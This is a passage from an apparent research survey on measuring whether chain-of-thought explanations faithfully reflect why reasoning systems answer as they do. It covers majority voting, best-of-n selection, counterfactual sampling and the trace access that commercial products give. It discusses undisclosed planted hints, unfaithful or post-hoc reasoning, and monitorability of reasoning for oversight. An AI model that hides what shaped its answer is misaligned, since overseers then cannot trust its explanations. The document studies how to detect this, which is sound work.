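| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Whole trace | 25.97% | 24.22% | 32.84% |

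As Liu and colleagues had predicted, the hidden answer raised the answer's score on all three benchmarks but not the score for the whole trace, while the hidden outline raised the score for the whole trace. In a third condition, the prompt claimed that an expert thought the earlier answer was wrong, and both scores rose when the model changed its answer.

Some of these changes are small. The outline raised the whole-trace score on Omni-MATH-2 by 0.82 percentage points, and each of the two averages has a standard error of about 0.45. Even with a hidden answer from a supposed expert, the score attributes more than 90% of the answer's dependence to its semantic support. A planted hint is part of the prompt, not a reasoning step, so it can affect the score only through changes in how the model uses the steps it writes. A disclosure score is better for checking whether a model concealed a particular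 hint.

The inefficiency score responded more strongly. When the model was prompted to avoid reasoning that did not contribute to the answer, inefficiency on MATH fell from 35.6% to 17.7%. When it was prompted to elaborate on its off-path steps, inefficiency rose to 48.5%. The starting value depends heavily on the questions, since a different set from the same benchmark gave 8.4%. The difference probably arises because a model can elaborate on off-path steps only if its original response had some. Removing the off-path steps and generating the answer again changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point in eight of ten model-benchmark combinations, so the graph seems to identify text the model doesn't need.

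The scores depend on the model that draws the graph. Liu and colleagues used DeepSeek V4 Pro, then repeated the work on MATH with GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The graphs' links agreed closely, with an average F1 score between 0.92 and 0.95 (1 is a perfect match), and whole-trace unfaithfulness varied only from 19.2% to 20.9%. All three models could still make the same mistakes about which steps support which. The method also needs full probabilities at every token, so it can't be used on systems that return only text.

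### Which question does each family answer?

All of these metrics concern the answer from a single model call. They differ in what they measure about the trace and in what a researcher needs to use them.

| Family | Question | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering, added mistakes, filler tokens | Would this call have given a different answer if its reasoning text had been cut, corrupted or removed? | The ability to edit the text and run the model again |
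| Paraphrase | Does the model's accuracy depend on the wording of the trace as well as its meaning? | A second model to reword the text, and correct answers |
| Disclosure | When a planted factor changed the answer, did the trace acknowledge it? | Runs with and without the factor, and a judge |
| Unlearning | Does the model's direct answer depend on stored knowledge that a step expresses? | The weights, and a training run for each step |
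| Prediction | Does the explanation help a reader predict the model's answers to related questions? | Related questions, and a predictor |
| Legibility and coverage | Can a person follow the text, and does it contain enough reasoning to reach the output? | The text, and a rater |
| g-mean² | Can this monitor tell from the trace whether a specified property is present? | Cases with and without the property, and a monitor |
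| Semantic reasoning graph | How much of the model's dependence on its earlier steps follows the logical links between them, and how much of it goes to steps that lead to the answer? | Full token probabilities, and a model to draw the graph |

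## What should be scored when many traces are combined?

A system that combines traces has two stages. In the generation stage, one or more models write the traces. In the combination stage, a rule turns them into one answer by counting, scoring, pruning or rewriting. Voting and best-of-n start combining only when every trace is complete, while tree search and debate alternate between the two stages.

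Single-trace metrics cover one model call in the generation stage. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) observed in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that faithfulness tests typically consider only simple question answering. A system that combines traces needs a score for each stage.

### Trace-level and system-level faithfulness

Trace-level faithfulness means that a trace reflects why the model call that produced it gave its answer. System-level faithfulness means that the published explanation reflects why the whole system returned its final answer rather than another.

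In the coat example, best-of-n can pass a test of whether a call's answer depends on its trace and fail a test of whether the trace explains the system's choice. The system returns C, 50 euros, and shows the user trace 3, which applies the mistaken rule that a rise and a cut of the same percentage cancel out. Suppose a researcher replaces that rule with "A 20% rise takes 50 to 60", lets the model continue, and gets B. The call's answer depended on the stated rule, so trace 3 scores well on dependence. But trace 3 does not explain why the system preferred C to B. The scorer gave 0.90 to trace 3 and 0.80 to trace 1, which answered B. If it had given trace 3 only 0.75, the system would have returned B, even though the text of trace 3 was unchanged.

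The opposite can also happen. Suppose a majority-vote system publishes the sentence "Three of five attempts gave 48 euros and two gave 50." This accurately explains why B won. The model may still have settled on each answer before writing any reasoning, in which case all five traces would fail an early-answering test. A single combined score would not show which stage had the problem.

### Influence and mismatch

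A system-level score has to compare the actual causes of the answer with the causes given in the explanation. The idea behind dependence scores, which cover the text of one trace, can also apply to any component of a system, such as a whole trace, a node in a search tree, an agent or a scorer. The score below combines known parts, but there are no published results for it.

Let $\hat{a}$ be the answer the system returned and $\hat{a}^{(j)}$ the answer it returns after a researcher replaces component *j*. The influence of the component is

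$$I_j = P\big(\hat{a}^{(j)} \neq \hat{a}\big) - r,$$

where *r* is the re-run change rate, which is how often the answer changes when the system runs again with nothing altered. Without this subtraction, a component would get credit for changes that would have happened anyway. A negative influence means that replacing the component made the original answer more likely, so the component was working against it. Because the explanation is supposed to account for the answer that won, negative values count as zero in the next step.

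The normalised influences $p_j$ are each component's share of the total:

$$p_j = \frac{\max(I_j, 0)}{\sum_k \max(I_k, 0)}.$$

Let $w_j$ be the claimed weight of component *j*, the share of the credit that the published explanation gives it. The claimed weights also add up to 1. The mismatch is

$$M = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j |p_j - w_j|.$$

The score is 0 when the explanation gives every component the right share of the credit and 1 when it gives all of it to components with no influence.

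This example returns to best-of-n on the coat question, with invented results. The scorer is a language model that samples its ratings, so rescoring the same five traces changes the answer from C in 5 of 100 runs, and *r* is 0.05. The researcher then tests each trace by replacing it with fresh samples from the same model, and tests the scorer by replacing it with another model of similar quality, running each test 100 times.

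| Component replaced | Runs in which the answer changes | Influence | Normalised influence | Claimed weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace 3 | 80 of 100 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Traces 1, 2, 4 and 5 (each) | 10 of 100 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Scorer | 35 of 100 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0 |

The claimed weights assume that the system publishes trace 3 alone as the reason for its answer. The mismatch is then

$$M = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.40 + 4 \times 0.04 + 0.24) = 0.40.$$

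Suppose the system added to its explanation that a scorer chose this attempt from five, and a judge read the new explanation as giving 70% of the credit to trace 3 and 30% to the scorer. The mismatch would fall to ½ × (0.10 + 0.16 + 0.06) = 0.16.

The re-run used to calculate *r* must repeat the same parts of the system as the replacement test. In the example, both tests keep the other traces and repeat only the scoring. Regenerating all five traces might change the answer from C in 60 of 100 runs. If the researcher subtracted that rate, 0.60, instead of 0.05, only trace 3 would keep a positive influence, its share would rise to 1, and the mismatch would fall to 0. An explanation that omits the scorer would then wrongly look perfect.

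Small influences also take many runs to detect. With 100 runs for each rate, the influence of 0.05 in the table has a standard error of about 0.037, so the true influence could easily be zero. With 1,000 runs for each rate, the standard error falls to about 0.012.

The mismatch has no value when all the influences are zero, because normalising them would mean dividing by zero. If all five traces had answered B in a majority vote, for example, the result would be overdetermined, since replacing any one trace would leave at least four votes for B. Setting the mismatch to 0 would count every explanation as faithful, and dividing the influence equally would assume influence that the test did not find. It is better to report the mismatch as undefined, and to publish the total influence next to it in every case. When the total is close to zero, the mismatch may be unreliable too, since influences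 of 0.01 and 0.03 normalise to 25% and 75% even if both are sampling error.

### What does it mean to replace a component?

Deleting a component is simpler than replacing it, but deletion can change how the system works. If a researcher deletes trace 1 from the majority vote on the coat, B and C are left with two votes each, and the result depends on a tie-breaking rule that the original vote never used. An aggregating model that normally reads five traces may also behave differently when it reads four. Replacement is the better default because it keeps the number of components the same. Deletion is useful for other purposes, such as finding out whether a smaller system would have given the same answer.

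A researcher who replaces a trace must choose what to replace it with. Using fresh samples from the same model measures how much the answer depended on that particular draw. In the example, the answer stayed at C for 20 of 100 fresh samples put in trace 3's place. If the researcher accepted only samples that ended in another answer, the change rate would be close to 100%, because the one remaining trace for C scored only 0.40.

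The choice of replacement matters even more for the scorer. A random scorer would choose each of the five traces equally often and return B in 60% of runs. Using it as the replacement would raise the scorer's influence from 0.30 to 0.55 and the mismatch from 0.40 to 0.50, even though the system and its explanation would be the same. Mismatch scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if both use the same kind of replacement.

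The claimed weights are harder to obtain, because explanations seldom contain numbers. A researcher could give equal weight to every component the explanation mentions, but then a passing reference to the scorer would count as much as a detailed account of it. A judge could estimate the weights, but Young's two methods of judging the same traces ranked the models differently, and estimating weights requires even more interpretation.

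Predictions would make interpreting the explanation less subjective. A person or model would read the explanation and estimate how likely the answer is to change if each component is replaced. The normalised estimates would become the claimed weights. This treats an explanation as a description of how the system behaves across several altered runs. Pres and colleagues formalise self-description similarly, using a function that scores one description against a model's outputs on a set of inputs.

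Omissions are also hard to score. Trace 3 contains no claim about the scorer, but an account can be incomplete without being false, as Zaman and Srivastava argue in their objection to hint tests. A claimed weight of 1 is fair if the system presents trace 3 as the reason for its answer. If the interface labels it "best of five attempts", the label is part of the published explanation, and selection should get some of the weight.

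### Holding the randomness fixed

When a researcher alters a component and runs the system again, the sampling noise also changes. Subtracting the rate at which the output changes in unaltered re-runs corrects for this on average. The researcher can also reuse the noise from the original run, so that the alteration is the only difference.

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, showed how to do this for a language model. At each position *i*, the model gives every possible token *t* a probability $D_{i,t}$. Their sampler adds a random number $U_{i,t}$, drawn from a standard Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of that probability and picks the token with the largest total:

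$$T_i = \arg\max_t \{\log D_{i,t} + U_{i,t}\}.$$

This picks each token with exactly its assigned probability. But once the random numbers are known, the choice is no longer random, so a researcher can work out which token the sampler would have picked under different probabilities.

Suppose the last token of a trace must be B or C, and the random numbers are 0.30 for B and 0.50 for C. The table shows the result for the original trace and two edited versions.

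| Version | Probability of B | Probability of C | Total for B | Total for C | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.21 | −0.42 | B |
| Edit that favours B | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.06 | −0.70 | B |
| Edit that favours C | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.39 | −0.19 | C |

With new random numbers, the edit that favours B would still produce C in 30% of runs, and a researcher who ran it once might attribute C to the edit. Reusing the old numbers prevents this, because the sampler then keeps its original token unless that token has become less likely relative to another. Chatzi and colleagues call this property counterfactual stability.

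Setting the same random seed is not enough when the edited run starts from a longer or shorter input than the original, because the random numbers no longer line up with the tokens. Chatzi and colleagues therefore store the state of the random number generator at every position, which takes little memory. Without these stored states, a method in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) can infer noise consistent with text the model has already written.

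In a system with many traces, the researcher has to decide which noise to keep. Replacing trace 3 with a fresh sample requires new noise, because the old noise would reproduce trace 3 word for word. The scorer or aggregating model can reuse its old noise. Rerunning the unaltered system then always gives the same answer, so *r* is zero and the influence is the change rate over many fresh samples. Reusing noise where possible comes closer to explaining why the system gave this answer on this occasion, whereas using new noise everywhere measures how the system tends to behave.

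Chatzi and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, using 2,000 user prompts. They changed one token in the first or second half of each response and regenerated the rest. At every setting they tried, reusing the original noise kept the new text closer to the original response than new noise did. Small edits could still have large effects. When they renamed the heroine of a short story from Captain Lyra to Captain Maeve, reusing the noise reproduced the next part of the story almost exactly, but the ending changed from a lonely voyage to a reunion with a lost love. Because the noise is tied to positions in the text, reusing it stops helping once the two versions differ in length or wording.

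Stability also biases the results towards finding that nothing changed. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that such token-level counterfactuals always raise the probability of the token that the model originally produced. Influences measured with old noise therefore should not go in the same table as those measured with new noise. Chatzi and colleagues acknowledge that stability is only one possible assumption about the sampler, and that different samplers with the same probabilities can give different counterfactuals. Common settings that exclude unlikely tokens also remove the guarantee of stability, although the old noise still kept the text closer to the original in Chatzi and colleagues' tests.

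### What can users of deployed systems see?

Most of these tests need records that only the operator of a system has. The table separates three levels of access.

| Access | Tests that remain possible | Tests that do not |
|---|---|---|
| All samples and scores | Influence of each trace and mismatch, if the user can also run the model and the combining rule; text-based metrics on every trace | Tests with the original noise, unless the sampler's state or the token probabilities are available |
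| Chosen trace only | Disclosure, legibility and coverage for that trace; dependence scores, if the same model will continue from edited text; all the tests in the row below | Influence of the discarded traces and the scorer |
| Summary only | Changes to the input; re-run change rate; disclosure in the published explanation; prediction of answers to related questions | Trace-level faithfulness; locating the stage at which something affected the answer |

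The main commercial products that combine work from several traces or agents mostly leave users at the bottom level. OpenAI offers a pro mode for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 that performs more model work than the standard mode and, according to OpenAI, "aggregates the model work performed to produce the final answer". The user receives a single final answer, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* guide. OpenAI does not specify in these descriptions how the work is combined or whether the additional work consists of parallel traces. It does not expose raw reasoning through its API, but developers can request a summary and see how many reasoning tokens the model used.

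Google describes its Deep Think mode more explicitly as parallel. When the mode launched in August 2025, 9to5Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think rolling out now for Google AI Ultra* (2025) reported that it generates many ideas at once and may revise or combine them before answering. Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, wrote that it explores several hypotheses simultaneously. Neither article explains how the system chooses between them. In February 2026, Google announced in *Gemini 3 Deep Think* that it was extending access through the API to selected researchers, engineers and businesses. For Gemini's thinking models in general, Google's *Gemini thinking* guide says that a developer receives an encrypted record of the model's internal state for each step of thought and, in some cases, a summary.

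SpaceXSI, which develops the Grok models, gives the clearest account of its combining rule but very little access to what the rule combines. Its *Multi Agent* documentation, updated on 24 November 2026, describes a system in which 4 or 16 agents discuss a request and a leader agent synthesises the answer. Customers pay for every agent's tokens, but by default the service returns only the leader's tool calls and final response. Developers can request the other agents' reasoning, tool calls and outputs, but the service encrypts them, so developers can use them to continue a conversation but can't read them.

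OpenAI's *Multi-agent* guide describes a separate service that lets developers see more. A main agent delegates tasks to subagents and combines their results. The live record shows when the main agent creates a subagent, messages it or waits for it, and developers can inspect each subagent's history in saved records. Of these products, this one comes closest to the top level of access, although the histories presumably omit the raw reasoning that OpenAI withholds elsewhere. OpenAI recommends subagents for independent tasks, such as reviewing separate documents, so their outputs are often parts of one job rather than competing answers to one question.

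Providers may have a safety reason to withhold traces. Korbak and colleagues considered whether developers should make chains of thought visible so that users could report problems, but made no recommendation. They feared that visibility would pressure developers to train the reasoning to look safe, which could make it less useful for monitoring. Giving complete records to outside auditors but not the public might avoid some of that pressure while allowing the tests in the top row.

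Anyone can still change the input to a closed system and read the final explanation. Suppose a user asks the coat question, gets B, and repeats it 50 times. Six of the 50 answers are not B, so the re-run change rate is 0.12. The user then adds a note that a teacher thinks the answer is C, and 26 of the next 50 answers are not B. The note's influence is 0.52 − 0.12 = 0.40. Of those 26 answers, 24 are C, and the explanation mentions the teacher in 6 of the 24. The disclosure rate is therefore 25%, before any correction for answers that would have been C anyway.

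This result shows that the published explanation usually omits something that affected the system, but not where the omission arose. The note may have changed the traces, the scorer's preferences or the leader agent's synthesis. The traces may even have mentioned the teacher before a summariser left the mention out, a gap like the one Young found between some models' reasoning and their final responses. A user can learn a little more by asking the same question with 16 agents instead of 4, or in pro mode instead of standard. If the answers change while the explanations give the same reasons, something about the larger system affected the result but the explanations left it out. However, the switch changes both the amount of computation and how the system combines it, and a user who sees only the final response cannot separate their effects.

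## How can majority voting be scored?

Majority voting is the easiest of the four combining rules to analyse, because only the final answers count. Anyone who can see those answers can work out which changes would have altered the result. Scoring is still difficult because changing a single trace often leaves the result the same.

### Does taking more samples change faithfulness?

An experiment from January 2026 applied a faithfulness test to self-consistency. The researcher gave four models the same 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, and took the majority answer from 1, 5 and 20 traces per problem. The researcher also asked each model to answer without written reasoning, with sampling randomness set to zero. A trace scored 1 if its answer differed from this direct answer and 0 if it matched. The faithfulness score is the average over all traces.

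This probe is a coarse version of the early-answering test by Lanham and colleagues, because it removes the whole trace at once. A model that can do the sum without writing anything down scores 0, even if it followed its written steps.

| Model | Accuracy, N = 1 | N = 5 | N = 20 | Faithfulness, N = 1 | N = 5 | N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.0% | 90.0% | 86.0% | 0.540 | 0.510 | 0.499 |
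| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.0% | 74.3% | 74.3% | 0.270 | 0.891 | 0.661 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98.0% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 0.440 | 0.476 | 0.541 |
| Gemini-3-flash | 81.0% | 86.0% | 83.0% | 0.260 | 0.212 | 0.217 |

The researcher concluded that the effect of voting on faithfulness depends on the model. For Claude Opus 4.5, the proposed explanation was that the model overthinks when it has to produce several traces, and second-guesses answers it would otherwise have got right.

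That explanation does not fit the design. The objections that follow are deductions from the published method and figures, not the result of running the experiment again. Let $a_0$ be the direct answer to a problem and $a_1, \dots, a_N$ the answers of the traces. The score for the problem and its expected value are

$$F_N = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(a_i \neq a_0), \qquad E[F_N] = P(a_1 \neq a_0).$$

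The right-hand side does not contain *N*. Each trace comes from a separate call with no access to the others, so the other traces cannot cause the model to revise its reasoning. More traces reduce the estimate's variance but do not change its expected value. Chance is also an implausible explanation, because 100 yes-or-no scores averaging 0.270 have a standard error of only about 0.044.

Some runs appear to be missing, because accuracy on 100 complete problems would be a whole percentage, not 74.3%. The only totals up to 100 that can give 74.3% after rounding are 35, 70 and 74 problems, so at least 26 problems seem to have dropped out. Yet the researcher's breakdown by difficulty covers all 100. In it, Claude Opus 4.5 starts with 78 correct answers, gains 14 and loses 18, which gives 74.0%.

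Missing problems alone would probably not raise the score to 0.891. With one trace per problem, the answer differed from the direct answer on 27 problems. Even if only 35 problems remained and included all 27, the score would be about 0.77 (27/35). Failed probes could account for the rest, because a trace would score 1 if the direct question returned an empty or unreadable reply and the program counted that as a different answer. Failed probes could also produce the whole rise without any missing problems, but only if about 85% of them failed at N = 5 and about 54% at N = 20.

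Two other figures suggest a fault in the processing. The reported 95% interval around 0.270 runs from 0.23 to 0.31, but 100 yes-or-no scores would give roughly 0.18 to 0.36. The researcher also counts 26 calls per problem for each model, which is 1 + 5 + 20 and leaves none for the probe. The cost estimate may have omitted the probe calls, but anyone repeating the experiment should save every probe reply and report how many were unreadable.

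The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that voting makes traces more or less faithful. Averaging over only the winning traces would give a score that could depend on *N*. Winning traces all share one answer, so this probe scores them all 1 if that answer differs from the direct answer and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the direct answer is C, and each trace has a 60% chance of ending in B and a 40% chance of C. The expected score is 0.60 for one trace, 0.68 for a vote of five and 0.85 for a vote of 25, although the model relies on its reasoning no more than before. Even this scoring would not explain the jump for Claude Opus 4.5, because with two competing answers per problem, an average of 0.27 for single traces could rise only to about 0.32 in a vote of five.

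### Who is responsible for a unanimous vote?

The mismatch score is undefined when all five traces answer B, because the result is overdetermined (any three traces would have been enough). No trace is pivotal, meaning able to change the answer by itself, even though the traces together caused the system to return B.

The same problem arises in elections. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, consider a candidate who wins 11–0. If a cause is something without which the result would have been different, no voter caused the victory. Their solution is to ask whether a vote would have been critical if some of the other votes had been different. If *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would make a voter critical, the voter's degree of responsibility is

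$$\text{responsibility} = \frac{1}{k+1}.$$

A voter who could never become critical in this way has a responsibility of 0. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch to make the vote 6–5, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. The table applies the formula to votes between two answers.

| Vote | Other traces that must switch first | Responsibility of each winning trace |
|---|---|---|
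| 3–2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4–1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 5–0 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 |
| 25–0 | 12 | 1/13 |

In the coat example, B won by three to two, so traces 1, 2 and 5 each have a responsibility of 1, and the two traces that answered C have 0. A low value is not a defect in the system, since people usually add samples to a vote to make the result more robust. Chockler and Halpern suggest using the measure for fault tolerance, where a responsibility of 1/3 means that the result survives any two failures.

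Responsibilities add up to 3 in a 3–2 vote and to 5/3 in a 5–0 vote, so they are not shares of the credit. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that the measure does not behave like a probability, even though it lies between 0 and 1. Dividing each responsibility by the total would give the mismatch score a value for unanimous votes. Each trace in a 5–0 vote would get 1/5, and an explanation that credited trace 1 alone would have a mismatch of 0.8. However, the division also removes the difference between a trace that decided a close vote and one that decided nothing, so the original responsibilities should appear next to the mismatch. This proposed use of responsibility in a faithfulness score has not been tested on language models.

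When votes are weighted, traces for the winning answer can have different responsibilities. Suppose three traces for B have weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and two for C have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, so B wins by 1.6 to 1.0. If either of the heavier B traces switched to C, C would win, so each has a responsibility of 1. If only the 0.2 trace switched to C, B would still win by 1.4 to 1.2. But if the 0.5 trace first moved to D, B would lead by only 1.1 to 1.0, and switching the 0.2 trace to C would then make C win. The 0.2 trace therefore has a responsibility of 1/2.

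Responsibility also depends on which changes a researcher allows. If the researcher could only remove traces, not switch their answers, B would keep winning a 5–0 vote until all five were gone. A trace would decide the result only after the other four were removed, so its responsibility would be 1/5 instead of 1/3.

A reader who sees one published trace but no vote count can only estimate the trace's responsibility. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame, which has no moral meaning here, as the expected degree of responsibility given what someone knows. If past runs suggest that 3–2 and 5–0 victories are equally likely, the expected responsibility of a winning trace is (1 + 1/3)/2, or about 0.67.

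Political scientists use power indices to compare how much each voter's vote could matter under a given voting rule, before anyone votes. The Banzhaf index, in its simplest form, is the share of all possible combinations of the other votes in which a voter is pivotal. With five equal voters and two options, a voter is pivotal when the other four split 2–2, which happens in 6 of 16 combinations, or 37.5%. For the Shapley–Shubik index, voters join the winning side one at a time, and a voter's score is the share of all possible orders in which they supply the deciding vote. With five equal voters, each scores 1/5.

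Both indices depend only on the voting rule, so they have the same value after a 3–2 vote as after a 5–0 vote. The Banzhaf calculation also treats every combination of votes as equally likely, which is unrealistic for traces from one model. If each trace independently has a 90% chance of answering B, the chance that the other four split 2–2 is only about 5%. Power indices are therefore useful for comparing designs, such as votes with different weights, while the degree of responsibility is better for explaining a particular answer.

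### How voting distorts dependence scores

If a researcher corrupts a single trace in a unanimous vote of five, the final answer never changes, however much that trace's answer depended on its reasoning. Even if the researcher corrupts all five traces, voting still changes the score.

Suppose that five traces all answer B, and that a planted mistake makes each one switch to C with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The vote changes only if at least three switch. For an odd number of traces *m* and a switching probability *q*, the chance is

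$$P(\text{vote changes}) = \sum_{j=(m+1)/2}^{m} \binom{m}{j} q^j (1-q)^{m-j}.$$

For five traces and *q* = 0.3, this gives 0.132 + 0.028 + 0.002 = 0.163. The next table shows how the result changes with the number of traces.

| Chance that one trace switches | Vote of 5 changes | Vote of 25 changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.009 | Below 0.001 |
| 0.3 | 0.163 | 0.017 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.7 | 0.837 | 0.983 |

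A researcher who scored only the final answers might conclude that a model uses its reasoning less when it votes over 25 traces than when it answers once, even though the traces are equally dependent in both cases. When that dependence is above 0.5, voting makes it look stronger instead. A study of a voting system should therefore report the average dependence of the individual traces as well as the change rate of the vote.

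The calculation assumes that all switching traces move to the same rival answer. If each is instead equally likely to move to C or D, and ties are broken at random, the chance that the result of a five-trace vote changes falls from 0.163 to 0.113. If each moves to a different answer, with the same tie-breaking, the chance falls to 0.025.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often wrong answers coincide. For a problem with *n* wrong answers, of which $n_a$ give the particular answer *a*, the collision index is

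$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

The index is the chance that two wrong answers, picked at random from the *n* answers, are the same. If three of four wrong answers are 50 euros and one is 52, the index is (3 × 2)/(4 × 3), or 0.5. Althoubi sampled eight answers per problem from two sizes of Qwen3, which can run with reasoning on or off using the same weights. MATH-500, AIME and AMC are sets of maths problems with open answers. GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice tests with four and ten options respectively.

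| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning on | 8B, off | 32B, reasoning on | 32B, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.509 | 0.379 | 0.487 | 0.297 |
| AIME | 0.263 | 0.141 | 0.193 | 0.096 |
| AMC | 0.253 | 0.218 | 0.594 | 0.163 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.771 | 0.650 | 0.744 | 0.609 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.748 | 0.601 | 0.771 | 0.590 |

Reasoning raised the index in all ten comparisons. It also reduces errors, so the two modes fail on different problems. Althoubi could repeat nine of the comparisons on problems where both modes had made at least two errors, and the index still rose in all nine. The assumption of a single rival is therefore more realistic for multiple-choice questions than for competition mathematics, and more realistic with reasoning on. However, the models made these errors naturally, and answers that follow a planted mistake may be distributed differently.

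The score also depends on whether the traces change their answers independently. If all traces switch together on 30% of questions and none switches on the rest, the vote changes on 30% of questions however many traces vote. The filler-token test is an extreme case because replacing the reasoning with dots gives all five calls the same input, so without sampling randomness they all return the same answer. For a unanimous vote, the filler score is then the same as for a single trace. Adding traces can therefore lower the score on the added-mistakes test and leave the filler score unchanged, even if the model uses its reasoning exactly as before.

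### What does publishing one winning trace conceal?

Traces can agree on an answer and reach it in different ways. In the coat example, trace 1 subtracts 12 from 60, trace 2 multiplies 50 by 0.96, and trace 5 tries a price of 100 euros first. All three are pivotal, so each has a third of the influence. If the system publishes trace 1 as its whole explanation, the mismatch is

$$M = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\right) = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

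That may be too harsh, since a reader who wants to know why the coat costs 48 euros loses little by seeing only one correct method. A judge could group the winning traces by their reasons and compare the groups. Traces 1 and 5 both raise the price and then take 20% off the result, so the judge might put them together. The published reason would then have two thirds of the influence, and the mismatch would fall to 1/3. If the judge counted all three traces as the same argument, the mismatch would be 0. Anyone using such a score would have to publish the grouping rule, and no study has yet tested such a rule.

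The omission is more serious when one of the reasons is illegitimate. Suppose that without any hint the vote is three to two for C. The user then adds a note that a professor thinks the answer is B, which makes one trace switch from C to B, so B wins three to two. The system publishes one of the two traces that worked out 48 euros without the note. That trace rightly doesn't mention the professor, because the note had no effect on it. A disclosure score for single traces would exclude it, even though the note changed the system's answer and the user has no way of knowing that.

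A disclosure score for a voting system should therefore start from the runs in which the hint changed the vote, and check the published explanation in those runs. Suppose the system publishes a winning trace at random, and *h* of the *w* winning traces followed the hint. If each of those *h* traces mentions the hint with probability *d*, and the others never do, the chance of disclosure is

$$P(\text{disclosed}) = \frac{h}{w}\,d.$$

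In the example, *h* is 1 and *w* is 3, so with *d* = 0.75 the chance is 0.25. Publishing all the winning traces would raise it to 0.75 but give readers more to read. A shorter alternative is to publish the vote count and one trace for each distinct reason.

Some reasoning models may produce fewer distinct reasons, which would leave fewer to publish. Althoubi cites Saha and colleagues (2026), who examined only correct traces and found that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers makes a model continue its reasoning in less varied ways. If so, a single winning trace would more often represent the others, but the vote would be closer to one argument counted several times.

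Publishing the vote count makes an explanation more faithful, but it may also make a wrong answer more convincing. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Althoubi, 2026) compares the expected accuracy of a vote over 64 samples with that of a single sample, and defines backfire as a loss of accuracy from voting. This happens when a model's most likely answer is wrong, because more samples make that answer more likely to win. The paper reports that voting backfired on 56.6% of GPQA-Diamond problems for one of the two models tested and on 65.7% for the other. Agreement among a few samples could not be used to identify the problems on which voting would help. A statement that all five attempts agreed may therefore accurately explain why the system gave its answer and still be poor evidence that the answer is right.

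### Weighting votes by how the reasoning behaves

Some systems weight each vote by a property of its trace. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara et al., 2026) cuts each trace after 75% of its tokens and has the model write a new ending. If the new ending leads to the same answer, that answer gets a consistency score of 1; otherwise, both answers get 1/2. The version that gave the greatest improvement on the hardest problems uses the cube of this score as the weight, so an answer that reappears counts eight times as much as one that doesn't.

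Suppose three traces give the answers B, C and C, and their new endings give B, B and D. The first trace adds 1 to B. The second adds 1/8 to C and 1/8 to B, and the third adds 1/8 to C and 1/8 to D. B beats C by 1.125 to 0.25, although C would have won a plain vote by two to one.

The method works because correct answers reappear more often than wrong ones. Iwase and colleagues tested five reasoning models on four sets of difficult mathematics and science problems, and found this difference in all 20 combinations, with gaps from 7.4 to 60.3 percentage points. For GPT-OSS-120B on FrontierScience-Olympiad, correct answers reappeared 66.0% of the time and wrong ones 22.3%.

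For the case of one correct and one wrong answer, Iwase and colleagues worked out when the weighted vote succeeds. Let $\pi$ be the chance that a trace is correct, and let $r_C$ and $r_W$ be the rates at which correct and wrong answers reappear. When the answer changes, both candidates receive the same weight, so only the repeated answers can separate them. With enough traces, the correct answer wins if $\pi r_C > (1-\pi) r_W$, or equivalently

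$$\pi > \frac{r_W}{r_C + r_W}.$$

With the rates for GPT-OSS-120B, the threshold is 0.223/0.883, or about 25%, compared with 50% for a plain vote. Real problems usually have more than one wrong answer, so the threshold is only a rough guide to performance.

Prefix consistency distinguished correct traces from wrong ones better than the other tested signals in 15 of the 20 combinations. Iwase and colleagues also found that the weighted vote needed a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens than plain voting to achieve 99% of plain voting's eventual accuracy gain, and 21 times fewer in the best case. The weighted vote did worse than plain voting for Nemotron3-30B on AIME 2025, where a single trace was already right 90% of the time.

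None of this measures faithfulness. The test leaves the first three quarters of the reasoning intact, so a repeated answer may mean that those steps led firmly to it, or that the model had settled on the answer before writing them. A system that favours repeatable answers could therefore give extra weight to post-hoc traces. Comparing early-answering results for high-weight and low-weight traces would show whether it does.

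The published explanation also has to account for the weighting. In the example with three traces, B won partly because of a new ending to a trace that had originally answered C. The weighted vote can even return an answer that none of the original traces gave. In that case, any original trace would show reasoning for a different answer, so the system would have to publish one of the new endings or describe the weighting.

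Other kinds of weighting seldom matter so much. Althoubi tested seven methods on eight models and five benchmarks, using signals such as token probabilities, trace length and hedging word count, but not prefix consistency. None of the 280 combinations beat plain majority voting after correction for the number of tests. The weighted and plain votes gave the same answer in 98.5% of cases, and where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. For these systems, an explanation that gives the vote count without the weights would usually still identify why the answer won. Recounting the same traces with equal weights easily finds the exceptions, and the explanation needs to mention the weights whenever the two results differ.

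## How can best-of-n selection be scored?

Best-of-*n* returns the answer of a single trace, and the system can publish that trace as its explanation. The reader then sees the text that led to the answer, as in a system without selection. But a scorer selected this trace over *n* − 1 others, and the basis for that selection may not appear in the text.

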